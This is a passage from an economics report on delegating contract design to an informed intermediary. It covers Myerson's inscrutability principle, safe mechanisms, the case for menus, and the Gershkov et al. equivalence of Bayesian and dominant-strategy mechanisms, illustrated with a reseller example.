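Thereze and Vaidya point out that if the intermediary could offer arbitrary mechanisms, the principal could permit only the centralized mechanism and lose nothing by delegating. This argument works for any Bayesian rule.

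The underlying idea is the inscrutability principle. Myerson's *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal* (1983) describes the dilemma of a proposer, someone with private information who designs a mechanism for others. (The literature calls him the principal, but he corresponds to the intermediary in this report.) To conceal what he knows, he must choose the same mechanism whatever he knows, but his information may affect which mechanism he prefers. He can resolve this by always proposing the same mechanism and making its outcome depend on what he later reports.

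Suppose that in some equilibrium a proposer of type $a$ offers mechanism $A$ and a proposer of type $b$ offers mechanism $B$. Now suppose both types offer the same grand mechanism instead. The agent decides whether to take part and reports her type, the proposer secretly reports his, and the grand mechanism produces the outcome that $A$ or $B$ would have produced. The agent found it worthwhile to participate and report honestly when she knew she faced $a$ and when she knew she faced $b$, so she also finds it worthwhile on average when she doesn't know which type she faces. Type $a$ could already have offered $B$ and would not have gained from it, so he reports honestly. The proposer therefore loses nothing by hiding his type, and he may gain because the agent's constraints now have to hold only on average.

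Mylovanov and Tröger (2025), in *Neo-Optimum*, give a numerical example. One mechanism yields payoffs of 1 to the first type of proposer and 0 to the second, and is feasible if the agents are certain they face the first type. Another yields 0 and 2, and is feasible if they are certain they face the second. A grand mechanism that lets the proposer choose between the two yields 1 and 2, whatever the agents believe. *Informed Principal Problems in Bilateral Trading* (2019) applies the same principle to a seller whose mechanism takes messages from both traders, so the paper needs to consider only equilibria in which all types of seller offer the same mechanism.

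The principle can fail if the value of refusing a proposal depends on beliefs. In *Mechanism Design with Informational Punishment* (2022), the parties play a further game if they reject the proposal, just as litigants go to trial when settlement talks fail. The proposer may then want to reveal his type to change how that game is played. The principle still holds if a separate signal can convey whatever his choice of proposal would have conveyed. This problem does not arise in Theorem 1 because the default outcome is worth the same to the agent whatever she believes about the intermediary.

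### Safe mechanisms

Myerson also defined a class of safe mechanisms, for which concealment does not matter. Zhao (2015), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Seller*, describes them as incentive compatible and individually rational for all players, whatever the buyers believe about the seller's type.

With one agent and private values, safety is the same thing as the four constraints in Theorem 1. To see this, let $w(\theta_1)$ be the probability that the agent attaches to each type of intermediary after seeing his offer, and let $g(\theta_1)$ be what she gains against that type by being honest instead of claiming to be $\theta_2'$. Honesty is at least as good for her on average if

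$$\sum_{\theta_1} w(\theta_1)\,g(\theta_1)\;\ge\;0.$$

If this holds for all beliefs, it holds for the belief that puts all the weight on a single $\theta_1$, so $g(\theta_1)$ is never negative, which is DSIC. Conversely, if $g(\theta_1)$ is never negative, no weighted average of it is negative. By the same argument, participation under every belief is equivalent to ex-post participation. The intermediary's constraints are unchanged, since his beliefs about the agent do not depend on her beliefs about him. The rules that a principal can implement through delegation are therefore the safe ones, with the intermediary as proposer.

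Myerson proved that a safe mechanism solves the proposer's dilemma if it is undominated, meaning that no other feasible mechanism is at least as good for every type of proposer and better for some. A proposer who has such a mechanism can reveal his type without making himself worse off. Whether such a mechanism exists depends on the payoffs.

### The case for menus

The trading plan depends on someone keeping the slips sealed. If the seller runs it himself, he can read the buyer's slip before filling in his own. Suppose the object is worth nothing to him and she has written 100. An honest report of 0 brings him 50, but a report of 80 brings him 5/6 of 80, or 66.67. If she has written 20, he still reports 0. She cannot detect the lie, because half of all sellers honestly report 80.

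A buyer with value 100 who expects this treatment earns only 16.67 by reporting her value truthfully, whichever seller she meets. She earns 33.33 on average by claiming a value of 20 (66.67 against a seller with value 0 and nothing against the other), so she lies and the plan fails.

Thereze and Vaidya defend menus partly because the agent can audit the intermediary even though the principal can't watch him. She picks the outcome herself, so she would notice if she got a different one. They call such arrangements "transparent", meaning that the proposer is not a player in the mechanism. The term comes from Zheng (2002), *Optimal Auction with Resale*, which studies auctions whose winners may resell the good and so become informed sellers themselves.

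Auctions raise the same worry. A seller who opens the bids alone in a second-price auction can invent a runner-up bid just below the winner's, and the winner will pay it without knowing it is fake. Akbarpour and Li's work on credible auctions covers sellers who may depart from the announced rules whenever no bidder can tell. *Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) places that work among studies of a principal who contracts with several agents one at a time and cannot commit to a public mechanism.

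The other argument for menus is strategic simplicity, in Börgers and Li's sense that nobody has to guess what others believe about them. With sealed slips, the buyer has to judge how likely each type of seller is. She also has to trust the seller to report honestly, and whether he does depends on what he believes about her. Myerson's plan is only just BIC, so a buyer with value 100 lies if she thinks the seller's value is more likely to be 0 than 80. Thereze and Vaidya consider simplicity especially important when a large firm deals with an individual consumer.

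Neither argument proves that the arrangement must be a menu. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) develops ways for a designer to commit to a mechanism without showing it, while still letting the player verify that honesty and participation are in her interest. If such a protocol also proved that the intermediary had fixed his report before reading the agent's, the auditing argument would no longer hold, though the agent would still have to form beliefs about him. Secrecy is also not rare in practice. Attar and colleagues note that some auctioneers have begun to disclose reserve prices to some bidders and not to others.

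The restriction to menus is most convincing when no third party can hold the two reports. An online platform that collects both reports before showing either is effectively a mediator, so Theorem 1 overstates what the principal loses when such a platform is used.

### What secrecy is worth to the proposer

An informed proposer's gain from hiding his type depends first on whether payoffs are linear in money. Maskin and Tirole (1990), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal*, studied a proposer with private values who offers a contract that the agent may accept or refuse. They proved that he generically does strictly better than if the agent knew his type. In their account, the types of proposer trade slack in the agent's participation and incentive constraints, as if in a market. One type may offer the agent worse terms than she would accept if she knew his type, provided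 that another type offers her correspondingly better terms.

Such trade needs types who value slack differently. When everybody's payoff is linear in money, they often don't, as an ordinary sale shows. A buyer values a good at $h$ with probability $\pi$ and at $\ell<h$ otherwise. The seller's own value for it is $c$, which is independent of hers. Let $q_\ell$ and $q_h$ be the chances that each buyer gets the good, and $t_\ell$ and $t_h$ their payments, all of which may depend on $c$. If the buyer knew $c$, the seller would face the limits $t_\ell\le \ell q_\ell$ and $t_h\le t_\ell+h(q_h-q_\ell)$. If he hides $c$, he may exceed them by amounts $\alpha(c)$ and $\beta(c)$, as long as neither is positive on average over $c$. His average receipts are then

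$$t_\ell+\pi(t_h-t_\ell)\;\le\;\ell q_\ell+\pi h(q_h-q_\ell)+\alpha(c)+\pi\beta(c).$$

The last two terms are at most zero on average, so concealment adds nothing to the seller's expected profit. A dollar of slack is worth a dollar to every type of seller, so the types gain nothing by trading it. A risk-averse seller might value an extra dollar more when his costs are high, and his types could then gain from trading slack.

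Mylovanov and Tröger (2013), in *Mechanism Design by an Informed Principal*, worked out the general case with independent private values and payoffs linear in money. They proved that the proposer can implement the contract he would have chosen before learning his type. Each type would prefer a different contract, but proposing it would reveal his type, and in their equilibrium all types propose the same one. In their 2025 paper, they show that in these environments Myerson's neutral optimum is also best for the proposer before he learns his type.

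They also give a condition under which hiding is worthless. The condition is that payoffs are linear in types as well as money, and that each party's gain over the default outcome moves in the same direction with its type, whatever the outcome. An ordinary buyer meets this condition because a higher value makes any chance of getting the good more attractive compared with staying out, so the buyer with the lowest value is the one closest to leaving, whoever the seller is.

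When the agent already owns part of the good, valuing it more makes her more willing to buy the rest and less willing to sell her share. Suppose that the proposer and the agent own half each, and that their values for the whole good are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If the agent knows that the proposer's value is $v$, the proposer's best plan is to let her choose between selling her half to him for $v/4$ and buying his for $(1+v)/4$. She accepts one of the two offers half the time, and his gain averages $1/12$ over all values of $v$.

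Mylovanov and Tröger's optimal contract does better by making her commit first. In this example it works as follows.

1. The agent pays $1/4$ and receives the whole good for the time being.
2. The proposer may buy it from her for $1/2$, which he does if his value is above $1/2$.
3. If she still has the good, he offers to buy it for $v/2$. If he has it, he offers to sell it for $(1+v)/2$.

His average gain rises from $1/12$ to $7/48$, an increase of three quarters. If the good is worth nothing to him, his gain doubles from $1/8$ to $1/4$. Only a proposer whose value is exactly $1/2$ gains nothing from secrecy. The agent's gains and losses, compared with keeping her half, show where the extra money comes from:

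| Agent's value | Proposer's value below 1/2 | Proposer's value above 1/2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | −1/8 | +1/8 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3/4 | +1/8 | −1/8 | 0 |

An agent with value $3/4$ accepts because she might keep the good. If she knew the proposer would take it from her for $1/2$, she would refuse. Mylovanov and Tröger observe that in linear problems like this one, the proposer gains by relaxing participation constraints, not incentive constraints.

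The result also depends on the parties' private information being independent. According to their survey, two 2008 papers studied correlated types. Cella showed that a proposer benefits from keeping his type private when it is correlated with a single agent's type, and Severinov found that with several agents the proposer can extract the entire surplus. The centralized principal profited from the same source in the sale with the signal, earning 1.5 from bets that the buyer accepted without knowing the signal.

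These results only partly answer the question for delegated contracting. When the intermediary gains nothing by hiding his information, he would be content to offer menus even if he were free to offer anything. But the principal may want a rule that the intermediary would never choose, and restricting him to menus can prevent her from getting it, even though the restriction does not hurt him.

### Facts that matter to both sides

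The proof of Theorem 1 used the fact that the agent's payoff from a contract does not depend on what she infers about the intermediary. This fails when the intermediary knows about a defect that the agent cannot see. Suppose a car is equally likely to be sound or defective, and only the dealer knows which. A sound car is worth $20,000 to the buyer and $12,000 to the dealer, and a defective one is worth $8,000 to the buyer and $4,000 to the dealer. The principal permits a single menu, which offers the car at $13,000. The dealer offers it whether the car is sound or defective, so the buyer learns nothing from the offer. She expects the car to be worth $14,000 and buys it. If it is defective, she loses $5,000, so the rule violates ex-post participation even though the principal has implemented it with a menu.

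Concealing the car's condition from the buyer makes a large difference. Suppose the buyer had to be willing to trade knowing the car's condition, and no outsider adds money. Let $q_s$ and $q_d$ be the chances that a sound and a defective car are sold, and $t_s$ and $t_d$ the average payments. The dealer with a sound car needs $t_s\ge 12q_s$, and the buyer of a defective car will pay only $t_d\le 8q_d$. The dealer with a defective car must not gain by passing it off as sound, so $t_d-4q_d\ge t_s-4q_s$. Together these give $4q_d\ge 8q_s$. Since $q_d\le 1$, a sound car is sold at most half the time, and the average gain from trade falls from 6 to 4.

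Thereze and Vaidya prove that their theorem survives unchanged if the agent already knows every fact known to the intermediary that affects her payoff. They split the intermediary's type into a common part $\theta_1^c$, which matters to both sides, and a private part that matters only to him, and they require that

$$\theta_1^c=\omega(\theta_2)$$

for some function $\omega$, so that the agent's own type determines the common part. A menu may then reveal the private part to her, but she has no use for it. A buyer who has read the same inspection report as the dealer satisfies the condition. So does a borrower, who need not think about the lender's costs once she knows the interest rate, although the lender worries a great deal about her risk of default.

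Without the condition, each menu is also a signal. Mylovanov and Tröger (2025) give the example of a buyer who may pay extra for a warranty both because it covers repairs and because it makes her think the product is better. They also analyse a worker who knows her own productivity $\theta$, which is 1 or 2, and proposes a wage $w$ and a task level $e$ to an employer. Her payoff is $w-e/\theta$ and the employer's is $\theta-w$.

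If the two types separate, the less productive worker asks for a wage of 1 at task level 0, and the more productive one asks for a wage of 2 and accepts task level 1, which is just enough to deter imitation. The employer breaks even on each, so the proposal is safe. But the task is pure waste, and it leaves the productive worker with $2-\tfrac12=1.5$. If both types instead ask for the average wage at task level 0, they each get $1+b$, where $b$ is the probability that a worker is productive. Both prefer this if $b$ is above one half. The employer then breaks even only on average, and would expect a loss if he knew he was hiring the less productive worker.

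Maskin and Tirole (1992), in *The Principal-Agent Relationship with an Informed Principal, II*, found that in such settings the best safe allocation, meaning the best one the agent would accept whatever she believed, sets a minimum for every type of proposer. An outcome can occur in equilibrium if it is at least as good for every type as that allocation, so there may be many equilibrium outcomes. A principal who delegates in these circumstances can sometimes do better than Theorem 1 allows, as in the car example, but she depends on the agent interpreting the menu as she intended.

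### Several agents

An auction house sells to many bidders at once, so a list of contracts is no longer enough to describe its offer. Thereze and Vaidya let the intermediary offer any transparent mechanism, in which the agents' actions determine the outcome and he has no further say. They assume that, given an agent's own type, the other agents' types are independent of the intermediary's. The theorem then carries over, with a mixed standard of honesty for the agents. For each agent $i$, every intermediary type $\theta_1$ and every possible lie $\theta_i'$,

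$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(Y(\theta_1,\theta_i,\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta_{-i}}\big[u_i(Y(\theta_1,\theta_i',\theta_{-i}),\theta_i)\mid\theta_i\big],$$

where $\theta_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' types and leaves out the intermediary's. Honesty must pay for every type of intermediary, but only on average over the other agents. Participation follows the same pattern.

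This leaves room for formats that DSIC would rule out. Suppose an auction house holds a first-price auction with a reserve price $r$ for two bidders whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. In equilibrium, a bidder with value $v$ above the reserve bids $(v^2+r^2)/(2v)$. With a value of 0.8 and a reserve of 0.5, she bids about 0.56, although 0.5 would be enough to beat a rival with value 0.2. The theorem does not require her bid to be best against each possible rival. She may learn from the reserve what an unsold lot is worth to the auction house, but this does not help her predict the rival's value.

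If types are correlated, something may be lost when the principal acts through an informed intermediary. An auction house that has heard of strong interest in a painting will set a high reserve price, and a bidder who sees it will expect tougher competition and bid differently. Her incentives must then hold given what the reserve reveals about her rivals, which is a stricter condition.

The extension still has only one intermediary. Competition between several would raise further problems, because agents could carry information from one to another. Attar and colleagues study principals who compete for the same agents, and find that a principal can raise her guaranteed payoff by privately telling the agents different things about how her mechanism works. A single uninformed principal who makes all the decisions gains nothing from such messages.

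### What the principal has to see

Everything so far assumes that the principal can tell which menu the agent received. In the sale with the signal, she earned 1.3 by having the intermediary ask 1 after a low signal and 2 after a high one. If the intermediary and the buyer can deal in secret, he will tell her he is asking 1, whatever the signal, and charge the buyer another 1 on the side. Buyers with value 2 still pay 2 in total, and the others don't buy. The principal receives 1 half the time, or 0.5 on average.

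How much the principal can recover depends on what else she observes. If she sees nothing that happens downstream, she can do no better than sell the good to the intermediary outright. After a high signal, the good is worth 1.6 to him, because he can charge 2 and sell with probability 0.8. After a low signal, it is worth 1. He always accepts a price of 1, but he accepts 1.6 only after a high signal, which occurs half the time, so that price earns her 0.8 on average. She therefore charges 1 and earns 1, the same as she would earn if there were no signal.

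Now suppose the principal can verify whether a sale took place, but not the price. She offers the intermediary two contracts. Under the first he pays 1.6 for the good. Under the second he pays 4 and gets 3 back when he sells it. After a low signal he takes the second contract and asks the buyer for 1, which guarantees a sale and lets him break even. Asking for 2 would risk losing the refund. After a high signal he breaks even under the first contract and can do no better under the second, so a tiny discount on the first is enough to make him choose it. The principal earns 1.6 after a high signal and 1 after a low one, which averages 1.3, and secrecy costs her nothing. But if he can fake a sale, he will also take the second contract after a high signal, claim the refund and then secretly offer the good for 2. His expected profit is then $3+1.6-4=0.6$, and she is back to earning 1.

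Earlier work on hierarchies also has mixed results. Thereze and Vaidya cite Melumad, Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1995) among several papers in which delegation matches the best centralized mechanism. They place McAfee and McMillan (1995) and Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2004) in a line of research on collusion through subcontracts that the principal does not observe, which can distort what she gets. That line goes back to Tirole's 1986 model of a supervisor who has private information about an agent and may collude with her. According to the summary in Liang's *Optimal Delegation via a Strategic Intermediary* (2013), the best collusion-proof contract is equivalent to giving the supervisor ownership and letting him subcontract. Theorem 1 assumes away collusion between the intermediary and the agent, and Thereze and Vaidya leave open how a principal should deal with it.

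Liang's own model, which has no money and an uninformed intermediary, separates the power to limit actions from the power to prescribe menus. The agent observes a state between 0 and 1 and picks an action. The principal wants the action to equal the state, while the agent and the intermediary each want it to equal the state plus their own bias. The principal gives the intermediary a list of permitted actions, and he can remove some before passing it to the agent. If the agent's bias is 0.2, the principal wants to cap the agent's actions at 0.8. An intermediary with a bias of 0.1 would prefer a looser cap, so he passes on the list unchanged and the principal loses nothing. An intermediary with a bias of −0.1 prefers a cap of 0.6 and imposes it by removing the higher actions. The principal's best response is to remove some moderate actions from the list herself so that he will let a high one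 through, but she cannot recover the whole loss. If she could prescribe the complete menu, as Theorem 1 assumes, she would require the menu that ends at 0.8.

A principal who prescribes a menu may also require contracts that nobody is expected to sign. Bhaskar, McClellan and Sadler showed how a regulator can use such latent contracts to match a centralized benchmark in insurance, where consumers do not care what the insurer knows but the insurer cares about their risk. For example, suppose that an insurer knows whether his district contains any high-risk customers, and that the regulator wants cheaper terms in districts that have none. She requires the menu for these safe districts to include a generous policy that only high-risk customers would choose. An insurer in a safe district loses nothing by listing it, since nobody there will take it. The policy discourages an insurer in a risky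 district from offering the same menu, because he would attract high-risk customers and lose money on them.

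## When the stronger standard costs nothing

A principal who delegates loses at most the gap between the best Bayesian mechanism and the best dominant-strategy one. In a large class of problems that gap is zero, so she does as well through an intermediary as she would by hearing from everyone herself. Economists identified this class over about twenty years by requiring less and less to stay the same when they replaced a Bayesian mechanism with a dominant-strategy one.

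### From the same rule to the same payoffs

The most demanding goal is to keep the whole allocation rule (who gets what in each case) and change only the payments. Mookherjee and Reichelstein (1992), in *Dominant strategy implementation of Bayesian incentive compatible allocation rules*, studied when this works. It generally fails unless the rule is already monotone case by case, so that a party's chance of winning never falls as its type rises, whatever the others' types. Awarding the item to the bidder with the higher value meets this condition, because a bidder whose value rises against a given rival can only go from losing to winning. The two-by-two table of winning chances violates the condition when the rival's type is low.

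Manelli and Vincent (2010), in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model*, also let the allocation change. They proved that for any BIC auction of a single good with independent private values, some DSIC auction gives every type of every bidder the same average chance of winning and the same average payment. A bidder who knows only her own value has no reason to prefer either auction, although she may win against different rivals.

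A shorter proof of this result uses a theorem from outside economics, which Gutmann, Kemperman, Reeds and Shepp proved in 1991. The theorem is related to the mathematics of computed tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from averages along lines. It concerns a function of several variables that stays between zero and some upper bound. Suppose that, for each variable, the function's average over all the others never falls as that variable rises. Then another function has the same averages, stays within the same bounds, and never falls as any variable rises. If the function is a chance of winning, the original passes the monotonicity test for BIC and the new one passes the test for DSIC.

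Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2011) brought the theorem into mechanism design in *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation Revisited*. They used it to prove equivalence for any choice between two alternatives and for auctions with symmetric bidders, where a single function describes the whole rule. Goeree and Kushnir extended the theorem in the same year to several functions at once, which a choice among three or more alternatives requires. The five published the general result together in 2013.

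### The theorem

The 2013 paper allows any finite number of parties and any finite list of alternatives, such as who gets a good or which bridge to build. If the principal chooses alternative $k$, party $i$ receives

$$a_i^k\,\theta_i+c_i^k-t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is its payment and $a_i^k\ge 0$ and $c_i^k$ are fixed numbers. For a bidder in an auction, $a_i^k$ is 1 in the alternative where she gets the good and 0 in all the others. Each party's type is a single number, values are private, and types are independent. Gershkov and colleagues call two mechanisms equivalent if

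- every type of every party has the same average payoff in both, and
- the average social surplus is the same in both.

Social surplus is what the chosen alternative is worth to the parties before payments. By the theorem, every BIC mechanism in this setting has an equivalent DSIC mechanism.

The condition on surplus protects the principal's revenue. Average surplus equals the parties' average payoffs plus their average payments to her, so if surplus and payoffs stay the same, her average revenue does too. Without this condition, she might have to put in money to keep the parties' payoffs the same.

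For delegation, a theorem about honesty alone would not be enough. In the sale with the signal, the agent's right to walk away after seeing the price caused the entire loss. But Gershkov and colleagues remark that their DSIC mechanism satisfies ex-post participation whenever the original satisfied interim participation. The reason lies in how they treat a party's lowest type, $\underline\theta_i$. If its average payoff was $U_i(\underline\theta_i)$, they divide that amount among the cases in proportion to its chance of winning in each:

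$$u_i(\underline\theta_i,\theta_{-i})=\frac{m_i(\underline\theta_i,\theta_{-i})}{M_i(\underline\theta_i)}\,U_i(\underline\theta_i).$$

Here $\theta_{-i}$ is the others' types, $m_i$ is the chance of winning in a particular case, and $M_i$ is its average over the others' types. If the lowest type never wins, it receives $U_i(\underline\theta_i)$ in every case. As long as $U_i(\underline\theta_i)$ is nonnegative, the lowest type never receives a negative amount. Higher types do at least as well in every case, so nobody regrets taking part.

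Under these assumptions, rules that satisfy DSIC and ex-post participation for everyone earn the principal as much as rules that satisfy only BIC and interim participation. Delegation lies between the two, so she loses nothing by delegating. This result assumes that staying out is worth zero to every type, which is not true of someone who already owns part of the good.

### Why the smallest sum of squares is monotone

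The proof has to find, among all the rules with the same averages, one that is monotone in every case. Let $q^k(\theta)$ be the probability of alternative $k$ when the parties' types are $\theta$, and define

$$m_i(\theta)=\sum_k a_i^k\,q^k(\theta).$$

In an auction this is bidder $i$'s chance of winning. In general it measures how fast party $i$'s payoff grows with its type. BIC requires that the average $M_i$ never fall as $\theta_i$ rises, and DSIC requires the same of $m_i$ itself, for any fixed types of the others. Gershkov and colleagues keep every $M_i$ and the overall probability of each alternative as they were, and pick the rule that minimizes

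$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i m_i(\theta)^2\Big].$$

To see why this rule must be monotone, suppose that all types are equally likely and that the rule is not monotone for party $j$. Then a low type of $j$ wins more often than a high type against some combination $A$ of the others' types. The low type does not win more often on average, so the high type must win more often against some other combination $B$.

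Suppose that, against $A$, we give each type of $j$ the same small chance of being treated as the other, which moves a small amount $\varepsilon$ of winning probability from the low type to the high type. Against $B$, we blend their treatment in the same way until $\varepsilon$ has moved back from the high type to the low type. Each type loses $\varepsilon$ in one case and gains it in the other, so its average is unchanged. The other parties' averages don't change either, because the blending only trades treatments between two equally likely types of $j$. But in both cases the two types' winning probabilities are now closer together with the same sum, so the sum of their squares is smaller. The original rule therefore did not have the smallest sum of squares.

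If types are not equally likely, Gershkov and colleagues replace each type by its rank in the distribution, and they handle continuous types by taking finer and finer grids. Squares are convenient, but any strictly convex function would work. A simpler method is to multiply the parties' average chances together and rescale the result. This also produces a monotone rule with the right averages, but some of its probabilities may exceed one.

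The two-by-two table needs only one step of this kind. Each bidder wins with probability 1/2 if the types match and 1/4 if they differ. The symmetric rules with the same averages are these, for different values of $\varepsilon$:

| Own type | Rival low | Rival high | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1/2-\varepsilon$ | $1/4+\varepsilon$ | 3/8 |
| High | $1/4+\varepsilon$ | $1/2-\varepsilon$ | 3/8 |

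The sum of squares is $2(\tfrac12-\varepsilon)^2+2(\tfrac14+\varepsilon)^2$, which is smallest when the two terms are equal, at $\varepsilon=1/8$. Every entry is then 3/8, and the sum falls from 0.625 to 0.5625. A high bidder who knows her rival is low no longer gains by claiming to be low, because her report makes no difference. The principal used to keep the good half the time when the types differed and never when they matched, but now she keeps it a quarter of the time in every case. If the two values are $\ell$ and $h$, average surplus is $3(\ell+h)/8$ under both rules.

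### What the repair can destroy

A principal may care about more than average payoffs and surplus. Gershkov and colleagues consider an innovation that would cut one firm's costs by $\theta_1$ or its rival's by $\theta_2$, with both savings drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A regulator wants the firm with the larger saving to have the innovation, but not if the savings differ by more than $\beta$, which is at most 1/2. A firm that far ahead might push its rival out of the market and become a monopolist.

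Let $\beta$ be 0.2. Against a rival with a saving of 0.3, a firm with a saving of 0.4 gets the innovation and a firm with a saving of 0.6 does not. The second firm would understate its saving if it knew the rival's, so the rule cannot satisfy DSIC. It can satisfy BIC, because a firm with saving $\theta_i$ wins against rivals between $\theta_i-\beta$ and $\theta_i$, and its average chance is

$$M_i(\theta_i)=\min(\theta_i,\beta),$$

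which never falls. The rule with the smallest sum of squares gives each firm exactly this chance, whatever its rival reports. The two chances never add up to more than one, because $\beta$ is at most 1/2.

Both firms are as well off on average as before, and surplus is the same. But the new rule no longer enforces the regulator's cap. A firm with a saving of 0.9 now gets the innovation one time in five even if its rival's saving is 0.1. With $\beta=0.2$, some firm gets the innovation 36% of the time under either rule. Under the new rule, about 63% of these awards happen when the firms' savings differ by more than 0.2, which the regulator wanted to rule out. A regulator who cared only about surplus would have had no reason to impose the cap.

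In this example, the new rule at least preserves each firm's average chance of getting the innovation. With three or more alternatives, even that may be impossible. Gershkov and colleagues (2011) used a stricter notion of equivalence, which requires every type of every party to face the same average probability of each alternative under both rules. They found a BIC rule with no DSIC equivalent in this sense.

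The 2013 paper recasts the example as a choice between a tunnel, a bridge and neither. There are two citizens, and each has a low or a high type with equal probability. In the simplest version, a citizen's benefit from either crossing rises one for one with her type, though the tunnel and the bridge may differ by a fixed amount. The original rule builds them with these probabilities:

| Types | Tunnel | Bridge | Either |
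|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| One low, one high | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Both high | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

On average, a crossing is built with probability 0.3 when a citizen's type is low and 0.4 when it is high, so the rule can satisfy BIC. It fails DSIC because, when the neighbour's type is low, the probability falls from 0.5 to 0.1 if the citizen's type is high instead of low.

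Any DSIC rule with the same averages must build something at least 30% of the time when the types differ. Otherwise, to keep the low type's average, the chance of building with two low types would have to exceed 0.3, and it would again fall as one type rose. But a low type's average chance of a tunnel and a high type's average chance of a bridge are both only 0.05, so when the types differ, the chance of each project is at most 0.1. The total chance of building is then at most 0.2, below the required 0.3.

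The weaker notion of equivalence leaves room for a repair, because it fixes only the average chance of some crossing for each type and the overall chance of each project:

| Types | Tunnel | Bridge | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| One low, one high | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Both high | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

The overall chance of a tunnel is still 0.2 and that of a bridge still 0.15. But a high type's average chance of a tunnel has fallen from 0.35 to 0.175, while a low type's has risen from 0.05 to 0.225. Payments make up the difference for the citizens, but the change could matter to people outside the mechanism. Gershkov and colleagues mention future generations, whose needs may depend on what current citizens know.

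This difficulty cannot arise when a single good is for sale. A bidder cares only about her own chance of getting it, so the probability that must rise with her type is also the one the principal wants to preserve. In the tunnel example, however, honesty depends only on the sum of two probabilities, but the stricter notion of equivalence requires each one to stay the same.

### Payments that match only on average

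The new payments also equal the old ones only on average. Suppose that two people have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a good which neither of them owns should go to whoever values it more. They can arrange this under BIC without any outside money. A person with value $\theta_1$ who faces one with value $\theta_2$ pays

$$t_1=\frac{\theta_1^2}{2}-\frac{\theta_2^2}{2},$$

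and the other receives the same amount. The second term does not depend on the first person's report, and the first term is the average payment in a second-price auction, so honesty is optimal on average.

The equivalent DSIC mechanism is a second-price auction that also hands each person 1/6. On average the winner pays 1/3, which exactly covers the two gifts. But in a particular case the payments add up to

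$$\min(\theta_1,\theta_2)-\frac13.$$

The dominant-strategy mechanism needs an outsider to take away about 0.57 if both values are 0.9, and to put in 0.33 if one of them is 0. Both mechanisms give every type the same average payoff, but only the Bayesian one works when the two people are on their own.

In a 2011 working paper that led to the theorem they later published with Gershkov and colleagues, Goeree and Kushnir concluded that the two standards are equivalent "if only ex ante or interim constraints are imposed". Requiring the budget to balance in every case is an ex post constraint. This is why there was a gap between the two standards in the trading problem with a seller's value of 0 or 3 and a buyer's value of 2 or 4, even though the types were independent and lotteries were allowed.

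A principal who delegates can therefore rely on the theorem only if she, or someone else, is willing to gain in some cases and lose in others. A manufacturer who collects a wholesale price and pays refunds routinely accepts such gains and losses, but a court that only sets the terms on which two partners may buy each other out does not take them on.

### Selling through a reseller

Thereze and Vaidya apply their result to a seller whose good reaches consumers through an intermediary. The intermediary can resell the good, keep it for his own use, or scrap it. Let his value for keeping it, $\theta_1$, and the consumer's value, $\theta_2$, be independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The good is worth nothing to the seller, who wants to maximize revenue.

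Suppose first that she sells the good to him and places no limits on resale. If he asks the consumer for $p$, he sells with probability $1-p$ and gains $p-\theta_1$ over keeping the good. His profit $(p-\theta_1)(1-p)$ is largest at $p=(1+\theta_1)/2$, so owning the good is worth

$$\theta_1+\frac{(1-\theta_1)^2}{4}=\frac{(1+\theta_1)^2}{4}$$

to him. If the seller charges a wholesale price $w$, he buys when this is at least $w$, or when $\theta_1\ge 2\sqrt w-1$. Her revenue is $w(2-2\sqrt w)$, which is largest at $w=4/9$. Intermediaries with values below 1/3 then stay out, and she earns $\tfrac49\times\tfrac23=8/27$, or about 0.296.

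In two cases, the good doesn't reach a consumer who values it more than the intermediary does. An intermediary with a value of 0.5 asks for 0.75, so he keeps the good even if the consumer values it at 0.7. An intermediary with a value of 0.2 never buys the good, so even a consumer with a value of 0.95 doesn't get it.

To find the most the seller could earn if she heard from both of them, start from the payoff formula. If a party with value 0 earns nothing, a party with value $\theta$ pays $\theta Q(\theta)-\int_0^\theta Q(s)\,ds$ on average, where $Q$ is its average chance of getting the good. The chance $Q(s)$ adds to the payoff of every type above $s$, and a share $1-s$ of all types lies above $s$. The average payment across types is therefore

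$$\int_0^1\theta\,Q(\theta)\,d\theta-\int_0^1(1-s)\,Q(s)\,ds=\int_0^1(2\theta-1)\,Q(\theta)\,d\theta.$$

The number $2\theta-1$ is called the party's virtual value. It is what the seller can expect to collect by giving the good to that type, after allowing for what she must leave to higher types to keep them honest. She should give the good to the party with the higher value if that value is above 1/2, and otherwise keep it. The higher of the two values is below $x$ with probability $x^2$, so its density is $2x$, and the best possible revenue is

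$$\int_{1/2}^1(2x-1)\,2x\,dx=\frac5{12}\approx0.417.$$

A second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 earns this amount. Its allocation rule is already monotone in every case, so it needs no change, and it satisfies DSIC and ex-post participation for both bidders. By Theorem 1, the seller can earn the same amount without communicating with the consumer.

The contracts that achieve this combine a resale-price agreement with a buyback:

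1. The intermediary chooses a resale price $p$ of at least 1/2 and buys the good for $p-d(p)$, where $d(p)$ is a discount set by the seller.
2. The consumer may buy the good at $p$.
3. If she declines, the intermediary either keeps the good or returns it for a refund of 1/2.

The discount has to make an intermediary with a value above 1/2 choose a resale price equal to that value, as in the optimal auction. If he asks for $p$, he receives $p$ with probability $1-p$ and keeps a good worth $\theta_1$ with probability $p$. His expected profit is

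$$p(1-p)+\theta_1p-\big(p-d(p)\big)=(\theta_1-p)\,p+d(p).$$

The slope of this is $\theta_1-2p+d'(p)$, which is zero at $p=\theta_1$ only if $d'(p)=p$. An intermediary with a value of exactly 1/2 should break even, which requires $d(1/2)=0$. Together these give

$$d(p)=\frac{p^2-\frac14}{2}.$$

For example, an intermediary who values the good at 0.8 agrees to resell it for 0.80, gets a discount of 0.195 and pays 0.605.

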